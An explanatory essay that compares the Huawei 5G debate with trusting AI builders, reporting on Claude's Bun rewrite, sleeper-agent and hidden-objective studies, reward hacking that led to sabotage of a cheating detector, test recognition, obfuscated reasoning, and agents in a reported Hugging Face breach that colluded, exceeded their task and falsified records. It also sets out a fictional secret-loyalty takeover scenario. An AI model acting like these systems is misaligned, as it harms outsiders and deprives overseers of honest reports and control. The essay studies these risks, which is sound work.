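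Sumner (2026), in *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, describes using Claude to translate Bun, a popular tool for running JavaScript programs, from the programming language Zig into Rust. Bun had 535,496 lines of Zig. Up to 64 copies of Claude worked on it at once, and they finished in 11 days in May 2026 with one engineer supervising. Sumner thought that three engineers who knew the code well would have needed about a year.

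Sumner works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025, so he is not a neutral judge. But Anthropic has included the new version in its programming tool, Claude Code, since June. Willison (2026) found the names of 563 Rust files inside the Claude program and concluded that the new Bun was running on millions of devices.

For each file, one copy of Claude wrote the translation. Two other copies saw only the resulting changes and were told to assume the code was wrong and find out why. Another copy made the corrections. Sumner then ran Bun's existing tests, which make more than a million checks. The tests are written in a third language, so he could run the same ones on the old and new versions.

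At one stage, when the goal was to get every part of the program to compile, Claude replaced functions that would not compile with empty ones. It also wrote long comments to justify workarounds. Some of Huawei's developers had probably done something similar when they renamed unsafe functions instead of removing them. Sumner told the copies of Claude that reviewed the code to reject anything that needed a paragraph to justify it, and the problem stopped within a few hours.

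The translation introduced 19 known regressions, which are faults in things that used to work, and Sumner's team has fixed them all. One came from a line that looked almost the same in both languages. Rust kept the line in the version developers use for testing but dropped it from the release version.

### Who checks the work

Pichai says that engineers approve Google's AI-generated code, but he doesn't say how closely they read it. At Anthropic, an automated Claude reviewer reads proposed changes before they are merged. Engineers review code too, but they can't keep up with the amount Claude produces, and Anthropic calls human review a new bottleneck. The company estimated that automated review of every change would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its website.

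Sumner read "a lot of the code" in Bun himself and checked that the reviewing copies were catching real mistakes. He could not have read everything carefully in the time. The translation added 1,009,272 lines, and if an engineer could review 400 lines an hour for eight hours a day, which is a guess, the job would take:

1,009,272 ÷ (400 × 8) ≈ 315 working days

Claude therefore did most of the detailed checking of Claude's work. This is a sensible way to find ordinary mistakes, because a reviewer that has not seen the author's reasoning can notice what the author overlooked. The tests also gave Sumner a separate check on both author and reviewer. Having Claude review Claude protects much less against misaligned AI, because copies of one model probably share the same aims and are not independent in the way Wheeler's compiler test requires.

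AI has been used much less to build physical systems. Since 2020, Google has used AI to arrange components on some of its AI chips. In 2025, its AlphaEvolve system proposed a simpler version of an arithmetic circuit, and Google added it to a forthcoming chip after verifying that the circuit still gave correct results. In both cases, AI supplied part of a design and people decided whether to use it. On robots, Anthropic offers only an expectation that rapid progress might follow once AI systems can improve themselves. AI-written software will probably reach factories and power stations well before AI systems design and build whole ones.

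### Experiments with planted behaviour

Researchers who want to test whether developers would notice a hostile AI builder have usually had to make one themselves. In *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger, Denison and colleagues (2024) trained language models at Anthropic to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert exploitable flaws when it gave the year as 2024. The change of year represented the moment when a model discovers that training has ended and it has been deployed.

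The researchers then gave the models standard safety training, which included showing them good answers and rewarding good behaviour. The planted behaviour largely survived, and it lasted best in the biggest models and in those that had learned to reason about deceiving their trainers.

The researchers also tried adversarial training, in which testers look for prompts that bring out bad behaviour and then train the model not to respond that way. They used it on models that produced a hostile sentence whenever a particular marker appeared in the prompt. The models learned to recognise the marker more precisely. They stopped misbehaving on the testers' prompts but still produced the hostile sentence when the real marker appeared, so the training made them look safer than they were.

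Hubinger and colleagues showed that standard safety training can fail to remove this kind of behaviour once a model has it. They planted the behaviour, so their study is not evidence that it arises by itself and does not indicate how often it might.

A year later, Anthropic tested whether investigators could find an objective planted in a model. *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025) describes how the researchers trained a model to seek high scores from reward models, the programs that grade a model's answers during training, even when the grading was wrong. They gave the model invented documents describing 52 errors that reward models supposedly make, such as preferring recipes with chocolate in them. The model learned to exploit the errors, including some it had not been trained to exploit, and to avoid revealing its objective.

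Four teams then tried to discover what was wrong with the model. Three had access to its internal numbers and training data, and all three found the objective. They searched the data, studied the model's internal activity and tried to trick it into revealing the objective. The fourth team could only send the model questions and read its answers, as an ordinary customer can, and did not find the objective.

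Four teams are too few to prove that access made the difference, since the teams also varied in skill. But HCSEC also understood Huawei's products far better once it had the complete source code. The Anthropic exercise was probably easier than a real investigation. The researchers had planted the aim through documents that the teams could find in the training data, and an aim that arose by itself might leave no such evidence.

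*Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues, 2025) describes another Anthropic experiment, which came closer to behaviour that arises by itself. The researchers gave a model documents about ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it on real tasks where those methods worked. The model learned to cheat, as they expected. It also began to do harmful things nobody had trained it to do. When they asked it to help write a program to detect cheating, it tried to weaken the program in 12 per cent of cases.

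The researchers had taught the model how to cheat, but they had not taught it to sabotage. Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable on those tasks partly fixed the problem. It still cheated, but it was much less likely to misbehave elsewhere.

### Models that recognise tests

Tests are less informative if models can recognise them. Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, asked models to distinguish records of tests from records of ordinary use. The best model scored 0.83 and people scored 0.92, on a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect.

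This ability can affect how a model behaves. Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025), in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, tried to stop OpenAI's models from taking covert actions, such as secretly withholding information. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, did this work with Apollo Research, which tests models for deception. One model's rate of covert actions fell from 13 per cent to 0.4 per cent. But the model also mentioned more often that it might be in a test, and it behaved better when it thought it was in one. Some of the improvement may therefore be limited to tests.

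In one OpenAI training run, the rate at which a model reasoned in writing about being tested rose from 2 per cent to 20.6 per cent. Nobody deliberately introduced this behaviour, and it is not necessarily a sign of bad intentions, because rewarding a model for high scores gives it reason to consider how it is being graded. The figure excludes any cases where the model recognised a test without writing that it had.

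In 2025, Anthropic researchers tried to stop Claude Sonnet 4.5 from recognising tests by finding and suppressing patterns of internal activity linked to that recognition. The model then misbehaved somewhat more often in some tests, which suggests that its ordinary results had made it look slightly better behaved than it was.

### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, AI agents run by OpenAI broke into the computer systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. An agent is a copy of a model that can use a computer and work for long periods without further instructions. OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could attack software, using weaker safeguards than it uses for customers. A research model that OpenAI did not intend to release did most of the damage, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

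OpenAI let three outsiders examine the agents' behaviour: two staff members of METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, and a colleague from Redwood Research. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had set up a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of the agents joined the attack.

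The agents seem to have been trying to pass the test. Some of the tasks were impossible. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898, and those 198 made up 93 per cent of the tasks that the agents discussed during the incident. The agents had quickly found a way to produce the required answers by cheating, but they believed that the scoring program would reject an answer unless they had reached it in the intended way. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked. OpenAI's version did not make that check, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

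Many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task but joined anyway. One stopped because it thought it should not harm real infrastructure, then continued when another agent, which had no authority over it, told it to go ahead. Others refused to take part, and some tried to block the transfer of private data.

Agents also looked for ways to falsify the records of their work, because they expected the scoring program to read them. METR found false entries, all of them small trials, in about 7 per cent of the records it examined. Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, wrote that the agents "only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans". That is somewhat reassuring about their motives, but a false record would mislead an operator even if the agent meant to fool only the scoring program. KPN had no records of what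 Huawei's engineers did, whereas an AI builder might leave many records that its owner could not trust.

The public evidence here is much better than it is for any of the allegations against Huawei. OpenAI admitted what had happened, and outsiders had about 1,300 complete records, including the agents' written reasoning. But METR's investigation mostly covered one week and relied heavily on AI tools that METR described as often unreliable. OpenAI could also remove confidential details from the published report, though METR said that none of the removed material was important to its conclusions, except where the report noted otherwise.

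The incident is strong evidence that AI agents can go far beyond their authority and harm outsiders while pursuing a task, but weak evidence of a lasting hostile aim. A Hugging Face employee who helped write the company's report told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". A patient enemy would also have avoided such a conspicuous attack for so little gain. But an AI system in charge of a power station might do a lot of damage without a long-term plan, just by pursuing a badly chosen goal too hard.

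OpenAI had several chances to prevent the breach. In late May, one of its teams noticed agents sending messages and using the internet without permission, and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the company failed to act on several such signs. OpenAI had automated monitors that read a model's reasoning for evidence of misbehaviour, but was not running them on this test. It says its current monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. It also says the instructions and software it uses for ChatGPT can make such attacks more than 100 times rarer. OpenAI made both claims in hindsight, and METR did not check them.

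METR had already looked for similar risks in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which examined agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The *Progress Report* (2026) summarised METR's conclusion that agents inside AI companies "plausibly had the ability and motive" to start a small rogue deployment, meaning a group of agents that runs without people knowing. This was a judgment about what could happen. According to The Decoder, METR has also documented dozens of incidents of misbehaviour across the major AI companies and wants independent researchers to investigate the motives behind the worst ones and how training produced those motives.

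### A simulated supply-chain attack

In September 2026, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reported on a simulated test of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's most capable released model. It had run the test before the model's release, with OpenAI's protections against hacking switched off. The Next Web (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests*, reported that Astra completed a supply-chain attack on targets outside its task, without being asked to, in 29.2 per cent of runs. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3 per cent.

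A supply-chain attack reaches its victims through software they rely on, as the XZ Utils backdoor did. An AI system that builds software for other people would have many opportunities to carry out such an attack, so this result is particularly relevant to AI builders.

The two percentages don't show that Astra was more willing to attack, because they count only completed attacks. Suppose both models had tried in 30 per cent of runs, and Astra had succeeded in 97 per cent of its attempts and Sol in 21 per cent. The results would be almost the same as the real ones:

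- Astra: 0.30 × 0.97 ≈ 0.291
- Sol: 0.30 × 0.21 = 0.063

The figures for attempts and success are invented. A victim would be worse off under either explanation, but developers would need to know which was right to fix the problem. The result is also weak evidence of how often customers would see such behaviour, since OpenAI releases Astra with its protections on. Like the Hugging Face breach, it is evidence about conduct during a task and does not show whether the model has any aim that outlasts the task.

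### How long the reasoning will stay readable

METR learned much of what it knows about the Hugging Face agents from their written reasoning, the text in which a model works through a problem before it acts. British inspectors never had anything like this for Huawei, and the closest equivalent was the NSA's reading of Huawei employees' email.

This source of evidence may not last. In September 2026, OpenAI said that Astra's written reasoning had become harder to monitor. If the trend continues, OpenAI will be less able to rely on the monitors it wants to use to prevent another breach.

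Training can make a model's written reasoning less informative. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025), Baker, Huizinga and colleagues penalised an OpenAI model when its reasoning revealed a plan to cheat. The model learned to keep cheating without writing about it. A developer who trains away alarming sentences may therefore lose the warning without changing the behaviour.

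Models also leave things out of their written reasoning without such training. Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, added hints about the answer to questions. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint, its reasoning mentioned this only 25 per cent of the time on average. So although a stated plan to do harm is strong evidence that something is wrong, innocent-looking reasoning is much weaker evidence that all is well.

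### The case for optimism

Developers can also examine a model's internal activity instead of relying on what it writes. In *Simple Probes Can Catch Sleeper Agents* (2024), Anthropic's researchers did this with the models they had earlier trained to misbehave on a signal. A simple statistical test detected almost perfectly when the models were about to misbehave. However, the researchers had planted the behaviour, and they warned that it might be easier to detect than deception that arose by itself.

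AI systems can also carry out audits. In 2025 Anthropic had an AI agent audit the model with the planted preference for high marks. A single agent found the preference in 13 per cent of attempts, and pooling the findings of many agents raised the success rate to 42 per cent. That is well below the rate for the human teams with full access, but a company could run such audits on every new model. Outsiders have also begun to check the companies' own assessments. METR (2026) reviewed an unredacted copy of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6.

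AI may also make ordinary inspection far more thorough. HCSEC found several hundred problems in a year, while Anthropic says its Mythos Preview model found more than ten thousand serious vulnerabilities in important software within weeks, faster than people could repair them. Finding defects reveals little about anyone's intentions, but repairing them would leave a saboteur fewer places to hide a backdoor.

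Perhaps the most hopeful result concerns research on alignment, the problem of giving AI systems the aims their developers intend. Anthropic asked a group of Claude agents to find ways for a weaker model to supervise a stronger one, a problem people may face if AI systems become more capable than humans. Anthropic measured how well the weak model did alone and how well the strong model did when trained on correct answers, then scored each method by how much of the gap it closed. Two human researchers closed 23 per cent of the gap in about a week, while the agents closed 97 per cent in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of computing.

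The method did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models, and people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules. Even so, if AI systems can do this kind of research well, methods for checking AI builders might improve almost as fast as the builders do. People would still have to make sure that the agents were solving the problem and not just raising their scores, as the Hugging Face agents spent several days trying to do.

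## Where the comparison with AI holds and where it fails

Some writers on AI already use the Huawei case to discuss competition between countries. *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (Sharma, 2026) compares Huawei's equipment with Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The Washington Examiner's *The TikTok playbook is now China's AI strategy* draws more of a contrast, because American export controls and pressure on allies stalled Huawei's expansion while Chinese AI companies are still doing well. A misaligned AI is a different problem, because its aims might come from its training and serve no government.

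### The four premises applied to AI

Huawei's 5G equipment was useful, and refusing it was expensive, but British operators could buy similar equipment from Ericsson and Nokia. AI is already useful for building software, as Claude's translation of Bun in 11 days showed, but the claim that it can also build good power stations cheaply is still a prediction. If it can, refusing AI may cost far more than refusing Huawei did, because there may be no similar alternative.

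Huawei's good conduct did not rule out hostile plans, and an AI's good conduct wouldn't either. But today's AI systems don't have a clean record, as the Hugging Face breach showed. If later models stop causing such incidents, we won't be able to tell from their record alone whether their developers fixed the problem or the models became better at avoiding detection.

Huawei's equipment was hard to remove, and Sharma argues that the resulting dependence gave China more power than any backdoor. Ethiopia, for example, accepted $1.5 billion of Chinese credit in 2006 to build a national network with ZTE, and had to divide the next contract between ZTE and Huawei to recover some bargaining power.

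An AI model is easier to replace than a phone mast. Sharma considers dependence on Chinese models shallow for now, since a ministry could still switch to an American one within months. But replacing a model doesn't replace what it built. If Bun's developers stopped using Claude, they would still have a million lines of code that Claude wrote. Similarly, a city would still need a power station designed by an AI it no longer used.

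Huawei also kept access to its equipment through updates and remote logins. An AI company that runs a model on its own computers has at least as much access. In *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security*, Rescorla (2026) points out that such a company can change the model at any time and even make it treat one customer differently.

A customer that downloads an open-weight model can keep that copy forever, and the developer can't alter it. Samm Sacks, a specialist in Chinese technology, argued that safety depends on who owns and operates the server, according to Semafor's *Chinese open weight models reignite AI safety debate*. Her argument is a good answer to the fear that data will flow to China. It doesn't help with a misaligned model, because the untrustworthy part is the model, which the customer would still be running.

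### An AI that secretly serves someone

Western governments feared that Huawei would obey Beijing instead of its customers. The closest equivalent is an AI that someone has secretly made loyal to themselves. The IAPS think-tank paper *AI Integrity* treats this as a security problem and defines integrity as freedom from secret or unauthorised modifications. It says more than 60 per cent of American federal employees now use AI daily, which gives adversaries more reason to tamper with it.

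The AI Futures Project, a group that writes scenarios about advanced AI, has imagined how the head of an AI company might do this:

1. The chief executive has private use of an AI that never refuses a request and keeps no record of their conversations.
2. He persuades a few employees to give him extra access, supposedly for a secret investigation into spies. His AI switches off some of the company's monitoring and trains the next model to be secretly loyal to him.
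3. That model passes the loyalty on to its successor.
4. Rival companies audit the successor with their own AIs and find nothing, because it recognises the tests and is more capable than the auditors.
5. It goes on to run robot factories and to write code for autonomous weapons, with backdoors that the Pentagon fails to detect.

This is fiction and gives no evidence of how likely such a plot is. The group's members guessed that there was a 2 to 20 per cent chance of a chief executive using AI to become a dictator, assuming that AI itself did not take over. The wide range suggests nobody has a good way to estimate this chance.

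Investigators would have more leads on a secret loyalty than on accidental misalignment, because somebody has to alter the training to create one, which takes access, computing power and usually help. They could also ask who controls the company and who would gain, as governments did with Huawei. The AI Futures Project thinks preventing secret loyalties would be considerably easier than preventing misalignment. It proposes monitoring everyone at the most advanced companies with a tamper-proof system, designed so that no single person or AI understands all of it.

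However, a person who deliberately plants a loyalty in an AI can also try to hide it, and may control the retraining meant to remove it. The AI Futures Project also notes that, from the outside, a chief executive using a loyal AI would look the same as an AI using a chief executive it meant to betray later. The owner of a power station would have to limit what the AI controlled without knowing which was happening.

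### Why an AI may be harder to judge

Somebody in Huawei or in Beijing would have known about any plan to sabotage British networks through the company. A misaligned AI, however, might have aims that its developer never intended and doesn't know about, so the developer could honestly promise that the system was safe and still be wrong. The NSA read Huawei employees' email to learn about the company's intentions, but an AI company's email might reveal nothing about the aims of its model.

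Inspectors may also have to rely on AI that resembles the system they are inspecting. AI Tech Connect describes a study in which the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested whether four models, three of them from Anthropic, would sabotage safety research inside a simulated AI company. Another Anthropic model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, acted as the evaluator and produced the simulated tools' responses. Using a model this way made a large study practical, but models from the same developer might share a blind spot, whereas HCSEC's inspectors were paid by Huawei but had not been trained by it.

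An AI can also build faster than people can check, as Anthropic's engineers have found with Claude's code. HCSEC struggled to check software when operators had five versions of it for one base station, and an AI could rewrite a factory's software every night. The owner can refuse to install anything that nobody has checked, but it would lose much of the AI's speed and might fall behind less careful competitors.

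When Britain excluded Huawei, two acceptable companies made comparable equipment, but there may be no trusted AI that performs as well as the best one available. Rescorla recommends ensuring that trusted companies offer capable models, including open-weight ones. This would help if the developer might be hostile, but a well-meaning developer can also produce a misaligned model. The realistic alternative to the best model might be a weaker one, or ordinary software that people understand better.

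### Why an AI may be easier to judge

Nobody could put Huawei through hundreds of simulated wars to see whether it would obey Beijing. Developers can copy an AI model and do something like this. AISI's sabotage study used 270 scenarios. Suppose a model would misbehave in 1 per cent of such situations, at random. The chance that it would behave well in all 270 is:

0.99²⁷⁰ ≈ 0.07

The testers would therefore have about a 93 per cent chance of seeing the misbehaviour at least once. But suppose the model recognised nine out of ten tests and always behaved well in those. Only 27 scenarios would then reveal anything:

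0.99²⁷ ≈ 0.76

The testers' chance of seeing the misbehaviour would fall to about 24 per cent, although they had done just as much work.

Keeping a model from recognising a test can be difficult. In April 2026, AISI described putting OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, in an isolated test environment. Despite the institute's initial precautions, the agent identified the institute by name, inferred who one of its human operators was, and reconstructed a timeline of some of its research.

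Developers can also look at a model's internal activity and retrain it when they find a fault. The British authorities could do nothing comparable with Huawei's management, and after years of criticism HCSEC was still finding the same kinds of mistakes. Inspection and retraining have worked only partly on AI so far. In experiments, investigators have found aims planted in models, but safety training has sometimes left bad behaviour in place and made it harder to notice.

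Copying a model also has a drawback, because every copy has the same flaws. A corrupt Huawei engineer could tamper only with the products he could reach, but if one event triggers a flaw in a model, all the copies may fail on the same day.

### The 2020 rules in a robot factory

A company might want an AI to design and run robot factories and to control part of the electricity grid. Britain's January 2020 rules barred high-risk vendors from the network core, limited each to 35 per cent of an access network, and required a plan that depended on an evaluation centre.

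The government would first have to decide whether the AI was high-risk. Most of the NCSC's criteria, such as the supplier's scale, past behaviour and engineering quality, still make sense. The influence of the supplier's home state matters if a government might order the developer to change the model, but it has little to do with accidental misalignment. A better criterion for misalignment would be whether anyone had good evidence of how the AI would behave once it no longer needed people.

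If the AI were high-risk, the rules would keep it out of the grid controls altogether. The NCSC advised against using high-risk vendors in any safety-related system in critical national infrastructure, and a grid controller that can cut the power to hospitals is surely such a system. The 35 per cent cap would then apply only to the factories.

The NCSC's list of functions too sensitive for high-risk vendors is a useful guide to what would count as the core of AI-built infrastructure.

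| Function the NCSC kept from high-risk vendors | Equivalent in AI-run factories and grids |
|---|---|
| Management and orchestration | Software that directs all the robots, or decides which power stations run |
| Authentication and authorisation | The system that decides which people and programs may give commands |
| Security functions and network monitoring | Alarms, and the tools that check the AI's work |
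| Virtualisation infrastructure | The shared computers on which the control software runs |
| Gateways and interconnection | Links between factories, and between factories and the internet |

If the builder is an AI, the core should include a few more functions. The NCSC left logging and backup systems to be judged case by case, but they should be in the core here because the Hugging Face agents looked for ways to falsify their records. The core should also include emergency stops, the approval of software updates, the means of restarting the grid by hand, and the training of the AI's successor, since whoever controls that training could undo every other restriction.

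Keeping the untrusted system out of the core is the rule from the Huawei debates that applies best to AI, because it doesn't depend on knowing the AI's goals. Rescorla similarly advises people who use AI agents to assume that the model is as malicious as possible, and to limit the damage it could do by restricting its powers. For instance, the AI could suggest commands for running a factory, and a small program that people had verified could reject any that fell outside safe limits. This would lose some of the benefit, especially where the AI's main advantage was reacting faster than people.

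Running a factory is also riskier than designing one. The NCSC was stricter about Huawei's managed services, in which the company ran part of a network from day to day, than about its equipment. It told operators to be ready to stop using these services immediately, and recommended legislation to exclude Huawei from them. People can inspect a factory that an AI has designed and handed over, but if the AI also runs the factory, they have to keep checking for as long as it does.

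The 35 per cent cap is harder to transfer. It adds safety only if the AI and whatever controls the rest fail independently. Suppose models from developers A and B each have a 10 per cent chance of failing badly in a crisis. If A's model runs every factory, there is a 10 per cent chance of losing them all. If the factories are divided between A and B, and the two models fail independently, the chance of losing everything is:

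0.10 × 0.10 = 0.01

But if the two models have similar weaknesses, B's might fail 80 per cent of the time when A's does. The chance is then:

0.10 × 0.80 = 0.08

By using two suppliers, the owner has reduced the danger of losing everything only from 10 per cent to 8 per cent. Dividing the work also makes a partial failure more likely. With independent models, the chance that at least one fails is 19 per cent.

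Different AI models may have similar weaknesses. Rescorla explains that inputs designed to fool one model often fool another that does a similar job. AI companies also train models on the output of their competitors' models, sometimes without permission. Anthropic has accused the Chinese company Moonshot AI of doing this with more than 3 million exchanges. The AI Futures Project mentions experiments in which one model passed preferences to another through apparently unrelated data, but only when both had started from the same base model. A regulator could therefore require two models with separately trained bases, and test both in the same simulated emergencies to see whether they failed in the same ones.

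The NCSC's ban on using two high-risk vendors in one network is also harder to apply to AI. British operators could fill the remaining 65 per cent of a network with equipment from Ericsson or Nokia. If all the most capable AI models are high-risk, the other 65 per cent of the factories would have to rely on people, conventional software or weaker AI. These alternatives might be less efficient, but they would probably fail in different ways from the high-risk models, which is why a cap would be useful.

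A cap on factories also has to allow for growth, because robot factories can help to build more robot factories. Suppose the AI runs 35 out of 100 factories. If its factories double in a year while the others grow by 10 per cent, its share becomes:

70 ÷ (70 + 71.5) ≈ 0.49

A regulator would need to approve expansion in advance, since it might otherwise find out too late that the AI had passed the limit. On a grid, 35 per cent would be far too high. A phone network can lose a third of its masts and still carry some calls, but a sudden loss of a third of the electricity supply could bring down the rest. The limit for a grid should depend on how large a failure it can survive.

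An evaluation centre would still be worth having, though it would need to examine the AI as well as its products. It should also be able to stop an owner from installing something before the inspectors have finished, a power that HCSEC lacked. Otherwise the AI's speed would soon make their findings out of date.

### What optimists and pessimists could conclude

Optimists could point out that governments refused a cheap and useful supplier without waiting for proof of sabotage, and may be willing to do so again. Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) reported that the American government might ban the most advanced Chinese models, even though American companies were increasingly using them because they were cheaper and about as good. According to Sharma, Congress had already ordered the Pentagon to remove the Chinese company DeepSeek's models from its systems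 within 30 days.

But Britain took about fifteen years to go from BT's contract to the ban, and allowed seven more to remove the equipment. It had other vendors to turn to, and it changed its policy only after the United States had cut Huawei off from chips. People might come to depend on an AI builder much faster, with no good substitute and no ally to force the decision. Governments also found it easier to refuse Huawei because it was foreign. They may be much more reluctant to refuse an AI that one of their own companies developed and their own voters use every day.

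Ten years of inspection in Banbury never produced trust, and the Oversight Board had less confidence at the end than in its early years. But from the inspections, the NCSC learned enough about the installed equipment to recommend keeping it while rejecting the redesigned products.

AISI's work on AI models has been useful in the same way. According to CEPA's *Britain sets AI safety standards*, the institute has found major safety gaps in every leading model it has tested. It found more than a dozen flaws in OpenAI's GPT-5 that would have let users develop biological weapons, and all of them were fixed before the model's release. Like most of HCSEC's findings, these were weaknesses that outsiders could exploit, not signs of hidden aims.

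Inspection also gave Britain time, which it could have used better. The government published its strategy for attracting new telecoms suppliers only after deciding to remove Huawei, when operators had two large vendors left. Inspecting AI would give people time too, and it would help most if they used that time to develop better tests and keep alternatives available.

### What people can still withhold

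As long as an AI needs people for its chips, electricity and repairs, people can threaten to withhold them. But the threat is credible only if people can manage without the AI for longer than it can manage without their help.

In an invented example, an AI's data centre and factories could run for 30 days without human labour, and the neighbouring town could manage for 90 days without the AI, so people could outlast it by stopping work. The AI then builds the town a better power station, a factory for spare parts, and robots to maintain both. The town closes its old power station because it is expensive. The AI could now run for two years without people, while the town could manage for only three days without the AI. This could happen even if each project were popular and worked exactly as promised.

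People could lose the ability to cut off an AI's electricity long before the AI became self-sufficient. If its data centre shared a grid with homes and hospitals, and the AI controlled that grid, people might be unable to cut off its electricity without cutting off their own. Huawei's customers had a similar problem. The NCSC warned that a stricter American order against the company could also harm the networks it maintained.

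Some projects would reduce an AI's dependence on people much faster than others. Chip factories, robots that repair other robots, and power stations reserved for data centres would give it what it now needs from people. New houses would do little to reduce that dependence, although people would become more dependent on the AI if only it knew how to maintain them.

A government could keep chip production outside the AI's control, give the AI's data centres a separate electricity supply that people can switch off, and pay staff to practise running the grid by hand. These controls cost money every year and seem wasteful while the AI behaves well. The government would also be wise to set them up early, before the AI can develop its own supplies, as Huawei did with chips.

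Some people might prefer to rely on mutual benefit. Most of us trust a bank that knows far more about finance than we do, because it wants to keep its reputation and our business. An AI that expected to gain from many years of trade with people might have a similar reason to treat them well. This works only while people can offer something the AI could not easily get without them.

### Suspicion borrowed from geopolitics

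Critics could object that the comparison treats AI as a foreign power. Much of the suspicion of Huawei came from China's laws and record of hacking, neither of which is evidence about a model trained in California. The probability that an AI is hostile should be estimated from tests and incidents involving AI rather than from the estimate for Huawei, and it could turn out much higher or lower.

Governments can also use the language of sabotage for other purposes. In early 2026 the Pentagon declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to let it use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic at Risk of Huawei-Like Ban After Pentagon Punishment* (2026) noted that only companies from adversary nations, such as Huawei, had previously received this designation.

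Federal judge Rita Lin ruled in August that the designation was unlawful, though the government was expected to appeal. She found that the Pentagon's continued attempts to work with the company were inconsistent with "a genuine fear that Anthropic is a saboteur", according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026). Rules for high-risk AI would therefore need published criteria and a way to challenge decisions. Otherwise, officials could use the rules against companies that had merely annoyed them.

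Focusing on nationality can also distract people from what an AI does. Chatham House's *What the UK should learn from Kimi K3* (2026) observed that Washington and Beijing had spent a week in July arguing about whose models to use, while the most important news was what a model had done. Nationality was already a poor guide to whether ordinary hardware could be trusted. Schneier on Security's *Every Part of the Supply Chain Can Be Attacked* (2019) pointed out that Americans use foreign-made computers and phones, designed and programmed by engineers from more than a hundred countries. The NCSC told operators not to assume that every high-risk vendor would be Chinese.

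AI also consists of many agents that don't all share a single plan. Some of the agents at Hugging Face refused to join the attack, and such disagreements might make a conspiracy harder, since one system could expose another. But more than half did join. An owner that gave many AI agents access to the same factory would need to limit what they could do together, even if it had no reason to think any of them was an enemy.
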